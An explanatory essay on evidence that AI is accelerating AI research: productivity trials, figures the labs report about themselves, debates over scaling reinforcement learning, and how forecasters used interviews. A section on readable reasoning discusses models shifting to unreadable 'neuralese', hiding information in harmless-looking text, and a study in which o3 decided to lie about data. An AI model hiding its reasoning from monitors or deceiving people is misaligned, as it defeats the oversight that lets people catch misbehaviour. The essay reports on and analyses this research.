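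In January 2026, Yi Tay told Latent Space that when a training job hit a bug, he would paste it into a model and relaunch the job, barely looking at the bug himself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, quotes several unnamed employees who make stronger claims. One said they had written no code for about five months. Another said people have the ideas, and the models implement and test them roughly ten times faster than before. Anthropic picked these quotations for an essay arguing that AI is speeding up AI development, so they are weaker evidence than an unplanned answer in an interview.

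### From faster coding to faster progress

Writing code faster, running more experiments and improving models faster are separate things, and a big gain in coding speed can lead to only a small gain in how fast models improve.

A researcher might spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 30 hours choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. If an assistant makes the coding four times faster, the same work takes 32.5 hours. The researcher then gets through 1.23 times as much per week, or about 62 experiments a month instead of 50.

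At Shazeer's half-joking success rate of 2%, the original 50 experiments produced one useful idea. The 12 extra experiments come from further down the researcher's list. If they succeed half as often, the number of useful ideas rises by 12%. If ideas like these account for half of the improvement in models, and larger training runs for the rest, models improve 6% faster. Even this gain assumes the lab has spare chips for the extra experiments.

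Making the coding instantaneous wouldn't help much, because the other 30 hours would still limit the researcher to 1.33 times as much work. That limit rises if AI also takes over some of those 30 hours, for example by watching training runs or diagnosing failures.

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei, speaking as a chief executive, guessed that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. A month later, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Despite the gap, both numbers could be roughly right if the respondents were thinking about their own output and Amodei about the company's progress.

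### METR's trial

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised controlled trial with 16 programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Each programmer worked on a large open-source project they already contributed to, and METR paid them $150 an hour. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

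The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use any AI tools on each task or no generative AI. Because the developers defined the tasks before this assignment, they couldn't make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

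Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

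These conditions favoured working without AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. The trial therefore doesn't contradict Bricken's remark about boilerplate. It also had only 16 participants. None were recruited as lab researchers, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the result, though, since the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor.

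Patel raised the trial with Amodei in February 2026. Amodei replied that the gain inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and that the company was under too much commercial pressure for people to feel productive without being so. But commercial pressure isn't evidence of how long a task would have taken without AI, and the developers in the trial, who were also professionals, were wrong about that.

### What changed in the follow-up

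METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including 10 from the original trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

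METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but AI only two.

This can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and half the time on the other three. The true saving is 22%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the measured saving is only 10%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

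METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. That some developers refuse to work without AI is also some evidence that it is useful, although they might refuse partly because AI makes the work more pleasant. Some developers in the first trial said working with AI took less effort, even though they were slower with it.

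### What the labs report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have much better data on their own staff than METR does, and both published some of it in 2026. OpenAI's figures come from its *Research acceleration* (2026). The August figure for Anthropic's R&D Automation Index appears in a Greek news article, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The companies reported every figure in the table themselves.

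| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80% (May 2026) | Share of code merged into its codebase that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic | 26% (August 2026), up from 1% in March | Share of AI research and development that its AI did with only high-level supervision |
| OpenAI | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | Eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work in its research organisation |
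| OpenAI | Over half (over six months) | Share of successful 4–8 hour agent tasks in which a person had to step in at least once |

Anthropic's figures for the share of code Claude writes and the increase in lines of code overlap heavily. If the number of lines grew eightfold while engineers typed as many as they did in 2024, and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5%. Anthropic admits that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality.

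The Automation Index is closer to research, but it measures AI's share of the work, not how fast people work. If people at a lab do 100 units of work and AI adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share is 26%, but nobody is faster at the original work. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff use Claude for tasks that wouldn't otherwise have happened, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. How much this inflates the index depends on how Anthropic weights the tasks. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

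Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a person had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's 64% of the time, up from 51% for an earlier model. This is reasonable evidence that newer models are improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong.

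One agent per researcher running around the clock would almost produce OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays, since 3.1 eight-hour days is about 25 hours. The figure therefore doesn't show that each researcher has gained the equivalent of three extra colleagues. It counts running time, so an agent that watches a training run all night adds more to it than one that fixes a difficult bug in ten minutes.

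OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This is the middle step in Bricken's chain, where faster engineering leads to more experiments. But researchers' available compute had also grown a lot, so OpenAI can't attribute the whole increase to AI. It expects overall progress to rise by less than these measures, because whatever is hardest to automate will take up more of people's time. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote.

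OpenAI said in the same post that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was judging this by its own metrics.

### Has research itself sped up?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, used OpenAI's data to argue against an imminent intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he accepted that AI was already helping to improve AI, but estimated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam reads the OpenAI data as showing that AI can automate only short chunks of research. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress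 was accelerating, and expected each gain in capability to bring a smaller speedup than the last.

The high rate of human intervention somewhat supports his reading. However, OpenAI counts a task as involving intervention if a person stepped in even once, so the count includes tasks where the agent did nearly all of what would take a person eight hours and needed only one short correction. OpenAI also reported that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. It used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, so the results may not apply to the vaguest research problems.

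Anthropic's own finding on pace was fairly close to Naam's. In a September system card, the company reported no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. This is a demanding test, because a lab could be progressing 50% faster thanks to AI and still fail it. It also suits claims about faster progress, since it measures progress in the models themselves rather than the amount of code.

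By November that finding may have been out of date. Woodhouse reported in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged its pace could now be twice what it was in 2024–2025. This is a second-hand account accompanying a video made for an advocacy group, and "could be" does not establish that the pace has doubled.

Better evidence comes from METR's report on Anthropic's internal progress, which Noahpinion quotes. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. But METR relied on private data and Anthropic's internal capability index, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. An outside check is still useful because Anthropic and OpenAI had been assessing their own progress, though thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought people had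 been wrong to wait for METR before believing what the two companies said about their pace.

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress to about 1.8 times its earlier pace. That would be much larger than Amodei's guess in February, but less than half of the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's researchers reported in March, when the models were weaker.

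### How well do people judge their own speed-up?

METR knows of only one study that compares people's estimates with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, which is its own 2025 trial with developers. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down. Their estimate of the speedup fell only from 24% before the tasks to 20% afterward.

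The wording of the question also seems to matter. In a later survey, run between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some unimportant tasks very quick, so people do more of them. For example, someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of two days appears to have saved a lot of time, but they might never have built it without AI.

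The respondents also estimated in hindsight that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. METR's trial was running at that time, and its developers felt about 1.25 times as fast but worked at 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey covered different people and a wider range of work, so the respondents' estimate could still be accurate.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR weakly suspects that knowing about the trial made them more realistic, though it may have made them too cautious. METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

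In another study, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks, which gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. Several of the staff also estimated their own savings, and every answer was below the calculated figure. But when METR checked the model against 34 human estimates, the model usually gave longer times than people did, so the staff may well have been closer to the truth.

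These savings also covered only the work that staff did with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of normal work in eight hours, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times, but someone who counts only the coding will report four times.

There is more than one way to correct lab researchers' estimates using the error from the 2025 trial. A fourfold speedup means taking 75% less time. The developers in the trial overestimated their time saving by 39 percentage points, and subtracting those from 75 leaves a 36% saving, or a speedup of 1.6 times. Alternatively, their tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they thought, and dividing four by that gives 2.7 times. The trial provides no basis for choosing between these answers, or for assuming that people using 2026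 models make the same mistake.

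## How did forecasters and safety researchers use the interviews?

AI forecasters need figures that the labs mostly don't publish, such as how much compute they use for RL. In May 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate that amount for OpenAI's reasoning models and how long labs could keep increasing it. Its main evidence was a graph from OpenAI, a rival's open model and an essay by Amodei.

### How far could RL scale?

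The graph came from OpenAI's livestream presenting o3. It plotted scores on the AIME maths competition against training compute, and the finished o3 had ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't say which kind of compute they meant. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute alone, because an early version of o1 on the graph scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with that little training in total would do very badly at AIME. Since o3 came out four months after o1, RL compute seemed to be growing tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year.

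That gives a growth rate but no amount, so Epoch AI estimated the amount from DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1. In an earlier issue of the same newsletter, Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and cost about $1 million. Two other open reasoning models, one from Microsoft and one from Nvidia, used much less, with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needing under 10^20 FLOP. But the companies had first trained these models on reasoning written by o3-mini and R1, so little can be inferred from them about how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

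Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls said that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend "hundreds of millions and billions" on this stage of training. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the smaller figures described any real model, and assumed that Amodei was guessing about his competitors from Anthropic's own data. It therefore used the essay only to set a loose upper limit, concluding that nobody had yet spent hundreds of millions of dollars, or more than about 10^26 FLOP, on RL. Patel was less careful that month when he paraphrased the passage to Douglas as "We're only spending $1 million on RL".

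The largest training runs of any kind had already passed 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times the estimated RL compute for R1. If RL compute grows a thousandfold a year and the largest runs grow fourfold, RL catches up in about 11 months. If o3 used ten times as much RL compute as R1, catching up would take about six months. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning models might then slow too.

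The starting point has little effect on when RL compute would catch up with pre-training compute. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of pre-training compute, whereas Erdil estimated about 20% for R1. Starting five times lower would delay the catch-up by only three and a half months. The growth rate matters far more, and it was estimated from a single pair of models.

Epoch AI listed several other ways the forecast could fail. Labs might run out of suitable problems, or RL might not help much outside maths and coding. The experiments needed to get RL working might also cost far more than the final run, though Epoch AI expected this overhead to shrink as the method matured. Its later study of research budgets found that final runs are a small part of the total, but the study covers all research, not just RL. The study also looked at whether companies that follow the frontier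 need fewer experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell.

Epoch AI used insiders' optimism sensibly. Researchers at OpenAI were confident that they could keep scaling reasoning models, and they had probably seen the model after o3, so their confidence was good evidence that reasoning models could improve beyond o3. Epoch AI didn't use it to estimate how much further they could improve.

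### What happened next

RL compute seems to have caught up with pre-training roughly on schedule, at least at one company. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL used about as much compute as pre-training. Outsiders can't check whether growth in RL compute then slowed to fourfold a year, because the labs don't publish the figures.

The slowdown in capabilities hasn't appeared. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year between the first two models and 14.9 between the last two.

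This is evidence against the suggested slowdown, but it doesn't refute the reasoning about compute. Epoch AI had said only that progress "may slow down" and that better data and algorithms could keep it going. The index covers everything a model can do, so larger pre-training runs and longer thinking time would also raise it.

### Ord's argument about RL and thinking time

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a gloomier conclusion in October 2025 from some of the same graphs. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* begins with the two charts from o1's launch, one for thinking time and one for RL.

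A hundred times more thinking took the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. A hundred times more RL took it only from about 33% to about 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. If the two slopes are a and b, matching an R-fold increase in thinking compute takes

R^(a/b)

times more RL compute. Ord read the slope for RL as half the other, which makes a/b equal to 2 and the answer R². Tripling the thinking is then worth about ten times more RL, and a hundredfold increase in thinking is worth 10,000 times more. Using the quoted scores without rounding gives a ratio of 1.8 and a factor of about 4,300, so the 10,000 is only an order of magnitude. A graph from the o3 launch shows a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

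Scaling up RL still added little to total training compute at first because RL started from almost nothing. Suppose RL used 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1 and 10% for o3. That tenfold increase in RL raises total compute by only 9%. Once RL matches pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

Ord also estimated how much more RL it would take to match the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which needed about a hundred times more pre-training compute. Earlier studies equated that with about a thousand times more thinking. Squaring that thousand gives a million times more RL. For xAI, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips behind Grok 4 with five data centres. He expected perhaps one more jump from ten times more RL, and after that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

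A month later, Ord softened this slightly in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allowing for "another jump or two" from ten or a hundred times more RL. He had also found a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirmed that he had read the range correctly.

Interviews played almost no part in any of this. Ord's companion essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), quotes Amodei on the shift from pre-training to RL, but the quotation comes from the same January essay that Epoch AI had used. The calculation depended on how long a model's attempts are during RL. Labs don't usually publish that figure, and Ord took it from DeepSeek's models.

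That calculation compares how much a model can learn per token in pre-training and in RL. Late in pre-training, each token offers about 3 bits of new information. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens offers at most one bit, so RL provides about 30,000 times less information per token. With attempts of a million tokens, it provides about three million times less.

This can't by itself explain why the slope for RL is flatter, because a fixed handicap moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope falls only if the handicap grows during training, which does happen when answers get longer, as they did for R1-Zero. The Oxford essay also warns that an upper limit on available information doesn't show how much the model learns. Ord guesses that RL will keep producing deep skill in the areas labs train on, with fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

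### A reply from Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers. But it points out that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, so Ord's exchange rate has no meaning for those tasks.

Epoch AI also objects that the cost of AI reasoning falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell by a factor of three in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI thinks costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $500 two years later. It adds that benchmarks may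 overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, which tend to be more brittle in real use.

The other objection is to the slope. Epoch AI considers a few points on OpenAI's charts too little evidence for it, and notes that the ScaleRL recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of the older GRPO method, though at far lower compute than o1 or o3. If the slope for RL doubled in Ord's calculation and the slope for thinking stayed the same, a/b would fall from 2 to 1, and matching a hundredfold increase in thinking would take 100 times more RL instead of 10,000.

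An interview could help settle how steep the labs' current RL curves are, since the labs must know this. Amodei's claim to Patel in February 2026 that RL scores are log-linear in training time doesn't settle it, because Ord's argument also assumes a log-linear trend. The two might disagree about how steep that trend is.

### "This decade or bust"

A lab researcher's influence is easier to trace in *Situational Awareness*, the long essay series Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. Douglas brought it up on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, just after Patel had summarised an argument by two earlier guests, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They thought that AI progress had depended on enormous increases in compute, and that limits on chips, power and money would make such increases impossible after about 2030, so if AGI hadn't arrived by then, the chance of it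 arriving in any given year would fall a lot.

Douglas said that a conversation he had with Aschenbrenner "turned into a section" of *Situational Awareness* called "this decade or bust". He described the resulting forecast as bimodal, with AGI arriving either fairly soon or much later.

If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same chance of AGI, the chance per year depends on how fast compute grows. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.7 years. If growth later drops to 1.4-fold a year (a made-up figure), it takes 6.8 years, so the chance per year falls to about a quarter of what it was. Erdil and Besiroglu used this reasoning to argue for caution about AGI arriving soon, while Aschenbrenner used it to argue that the 2020s were the decade to watch. They disagreed about whether the remaining increases would be enough to reach AGI.

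This is only Douglas's account, but it is consistent with what Aschenbrenner wrote. In the opening pages of his essay, Aschenbrenner thanked Douglas and Patel, among others, for "formative discussions", and gave his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". Readers in 2024 couldn't have known which argument came from which conversation, so a reader who then heard Douglas make the same argument in 2025 might easily have taken it for independent support.

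### What went into AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is probably the best-known forecast of this period. In its scenario, AI systems nearly take over coding in early 2027 and become far better than people at every cognitive task about a year later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024.

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained how the team wrote it in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. The date in the story was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024. It came from an intuition that models were already very good at most things except tasks with many steps, and that labs mainly had to train them for those. The team made the detailed forecasts of timelines and takeoff fairly late, and Lifland said they were mainly meant to explain the team's reasoning. By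 then, changing the date would have been a lot of work.

The company FutureSearch co-wrote the timelines forecast and disagreed with part of it. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) expected the same events much later, partly because real experiments take weeks or months. Their point resembles Douglas's about experiments holding Gemini back, but they present it as their own judgement. Their forecasters came from fields such as mathematics, theoretical physics and cognitive science.

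Lab researchers contributed to *AI 2027*, mostly in private. The website lists expert feedback and experience at OpenAI among its sources, and Lifland and Kokotajlo had asked eight AI researchers their question about top employees. There is little evidence that podcast interviews mattered. The project's later model, from December 2025, starts from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. The clearest example of a forecast based on a podcast remark is still Inference Magazine's, which used Douglas's "five times faster".

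Interviews are more useful for checking such forecasts afterwards. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software progress 50% faster by early 2026. That February, Amodei guessed that the speedup at Anthropic was 15% to 20%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but his guess suggests that the scenario's was somewhat too high.

Patel also put forecasters' questions to the researchers. He had been debating with Kokotajlo how many advances need deep understanding and how many come from trying lots of things, and he asked Douglas and Bricken about this using two of DeepSeek's ideas as examples. Patel thought one, a way of compressing the model's working memory, had required real insight. Douglas agreed that DeepSeek had probably found the other, a method of spreading work evenly across parts of the model, by trying many options. Neither Douglas nor Bricken would estimate what fraction of advances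 came from each approach.

Patel and Douglas discussed two estimates of how many artificial workers AI chips could support by 2028, which differed by a factor of a hundred. Patel started with the figure of 100 million H100-equivalent chips from *AI 2027*. He cited an estimate that one H100 does about as much computation as a human brain, which would allow 100 million workers. Douglas then guessed that a chip could run a large model at 1,000 tokens a second. Patel recalled a paper that put human thought at 10 tokens a second, so each chip would equal a hundred people and the total would be 10 billion. Both said this calculation works only if a model's tokens are equivalent to a person's.

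### Will models keep reasoning in readable text?

When a model writes out its reasoning in English, safety researchers can read it and, for example, catch the model planning to cheat on a test. In *AI 2027*, this stops working when the models start to think in "neuralese", an internal code made of long lists of numbers that people can't read. Patel asked Douglas and Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast whether future models would think in neuralese.

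Douglas said there had so far been "a surprisingly strong bias" towards ordinary text, which seemed to work very well. He added that models already do some neuralese, since a lot of computation happens inside the network before each token comes out. Bricken distinguished this hidden planning from a model writing its notes in an alien language.

He gave an example of the hidden kind, found by the research organisation Transluce. When someone asks a Llama model who Nicholas Carlini is, it replies that it doesn't know, but features for AI and computer security, both of which Carlini works on, become active inside the network. So even readable text can leave out information the model has.

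Bricken thought that a shift to an unreadable language was "somewhat likely", because tokens cost money, which gives labs a reason to compress the reasoning. Douglas expected the pressure to depend on whether agents work with people, who need to understand them, or mostly with each other. Patel objected that someone would still have to decide to train several agents together in this way. Bricken also worried that a model could hide information in invisible spaces within harmless-looking text.

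This can help a safety researcher choose a problem. If Bricken is right about cost, it's worth watching whether labs reward short reasoning. Douglas's point is a reason to look for trouble in training with several agents. He also said that interpretability becomes "dramatically more important" if models shift towards neuralese.

But it's hard to find anyone who chose a problem because of this conversation. Most of the forum posts on the subject start from papers or code. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* (Biddulph, 2025), published four months before the interview, discusses COCONUT, a method from Meta in which the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing a token. This lets the model consider several paths at once, so it does better on some logic problems that need a lot of backtracking, and in fewer steps. It also removes the readable text. A commenter,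 Cole Wyeth, guessed that the idea was hard to get working, since it is fairly obvious and nobody seemed to have convincing results. *Reflections on Neuralese* is based on a reading of the relevant code.

Andresen's post *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* starts from a September 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The paper printed o3's private reasoning as the model decided to lie about scientific data, and the English in that reasoning is garbled and hard to follow. This is closer to Bricken's alien language than COCONUT is, because o3 still writes words but uses them strangely. The post, which also circulated as *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, compares written reasoning to scratch paper. A person who writes down an intermediate result can stop holding it in memory, and a model that does the same can solve problems too long for a single pass through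 the network.

By then, the labs' own researchers had raised the concern in a paper. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to consider how their training choices affect the readability of a model's reasoning. Safety researchers could cite that paper, so they had little need to cite a podcast.

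New researchers also get problems through Anthropic's fellowship programme. Bricken said he was mentoring one project there and had five that he wanted people to work on. Unlike podcast listeners, fellows who take on one of these projects are given the problem and regular advice about it.

### Digests on the forums

Many people in AI safety encounter these interviews through written digests on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through some of Patel's episodes point by point on LessWrong, including the one with Karpathy, and argues with the guests' claims. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, posts summaries of his own episodes on the EA Forum, using the guest's main claims as headings and giving the reasons under each.

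Wiblin's guests include safety researchers at the labs, who give much more direct advice about what to work on than Douglas did. In Wiblin's digest of two conversations from July 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says he no longer hopes to reverse-engineer models completely. He has gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal", partly because probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, have beaten much fancier techniques. Someone entering the field could reasonably decide to try a probe first.

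Rohin Shah, also at Google DeepMind, based some of his advice on what it is like to build a model. According to Wiblin's digest, he thinks safety advocates should treat frontier companies as apathetic, not hostile. A model like Gemini has to satisfy so many interacting constraints that changing one can upset others unpredictably, so even a welcome safety measure is hard to add. Dean had told Patel about the same problem with changes meant to improve the model. Shah also thinks the safety community overemphasizes tests before each release, though he makes an exception for tests of a model's tendency to misbehave, which can change a lot between versions.

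Digests can also bring an interview remark into a forecasting debate. An EA Forum summary of Sutskever's November 2025 interview highlighted his second-hand remark that RL now used more compute than pre-training. The summary said this would confirm part of Ord's argument if true, but called the source vague. The remark would have sounded like inside information to a reader who skipped that warning.

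Digests make a three-hour conversation searchable, but the host still asks the questions. Patel wrote in the notes to his first episode with Douglas and Bricken that people would be shocked by how much he had learned "just from talking with them", and that this was why listeners had enjoyed his other AI interviews. So Douglas and Bricken probably also influenced interviews in which neither of them appears, in ways that citations would not show.

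### Do the interviews help competitors?

The same openness could help rival developers. Aschenbrenner made the closest published argument in *Situational Awareness*, where he complained that lab staff talk too freely at San Francisco parties and warned that leaked algorithmic secrets would help China catch up. His complaint is hard to square with his own use of gossip as a source. It was also about private talk, which is usually less guarded than a podcast.

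Safety researchers have had a similar debate about their own papers. In a 2023 post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan weighed the benefits of publishing interpretability research against the risk that it would speed up AI development. Detailed arguments of this kind about podcasts are hard to find.

The risk from podcasts is probably small compared with that from papers, because an engineer can't copy a method from a remark as general as "RL finally worked". Douglas told Patel that he could infer a lot about DeepSeek's thinking from its papers, including which hardware limit had prompted which change. He also pointed out that DeepSeek had adopted multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once, from a paper by Meta, though Meta hadn't used the method in Llama.

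Competitors can still learn where to look from a general remark. Amodei's remark about how much a little RL spending could achieve would have helped a small lab decide whether to try it, if he had made it earlier. He wrote it after DeepSeek had released R1, when any lab could already read how DeepSeek had done it.

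## Which of the researchers' predictions came true?

Early in the May 2025 episode, Patel said he wished they had recorded predictions the year before. Bricken replied, "Hold us accountable", and Douglas later made several forecasts with dates. Judging from memory, Douglas thought coding agents had progressed roughly as he expected. He thought computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs through the screen, was a little behind.

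The notes for that Dwarkesh Podcast episode included the line "See you next year for v3", but no third episode seems to have come out by the end of November 2026. The nearest thing to a review of the predictions is an interview that Douglas gave to TBPN, a technology talk show, in February. TBPN Digest's summary, *Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), reports that Anthropic's coding tool had doubled its share of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub to 4% in six weeks. Anthropic said this matched the expectations in *Situational Awareness*, which is Aschenbrenner's forecast, not Douglas's.

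These are the main forecasts from the May 2025 episode, with verdicts as of the end of November 2026. Douglas made all of them except the last.

| Claim | Deadline | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents do nearly a full day of a junior engineer's work, or manage a couple of hours competently on their own | End of 2025 to May 2026 | The best models could do day-long test tasks about half the time, but did much worse on real work | Partly true |
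| An agent can go into Photoshop, select a particular photo and apply three effects in a row | May 2026 | Agents matched people on a standard test that includes image editing | Probably true |
| Flight booking is "totally solved" | May 2026 | Agents could fill in the forms but still failed about a quarter of ordinary computer tasks | Partly true |
| AI can click through tax software, but nobody should trust it to do their taxes alone | May 2026 | The same failure rate | Probably true |
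| Agents reliably fill in company expense reports | End of 2026 | – | Not due |
| Agents do a person's whole tax return, if someone at a lab cares about it | End of 2026 | The condition excuses any failure | Too vague |
| Models point out the parts of a task they are unsure about | End of 2026 | – | Not due |
| US labs' lead over DeepSeek in RL compute grows | End of 2025 | xAI's RL grew to match its pre-training, while DeepSeek's stayed much smaller | Almost certainly true |
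| A drop-in white-collar worker is very likely in two years and almost certain in five | May 2027 and May 2030 | – | Not due |
| There is a severe shortage of compute for running models | 2027–2028 | Use is growing fast | Not due |
| Bricken: the question becomes how to run and check 100 agents, not whether one agent can do a task | None | Many developers now run several agents at once | Too vague |

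### A day of junior engineering

Douglas gave two thresholds in his prediction about software agents. "Close to a day" of a junior engineer's work is about eight hours, while "a couple of hours" is much easier to meet. He also didn't give a success rate, and whether he was right depends heavily on it.

The best-known yardstick is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a logistic curve for each model, which can be written as

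P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which P is 80%. Both horizons measure the time a person needs, not the time the agent works, which is usually several times shorter.

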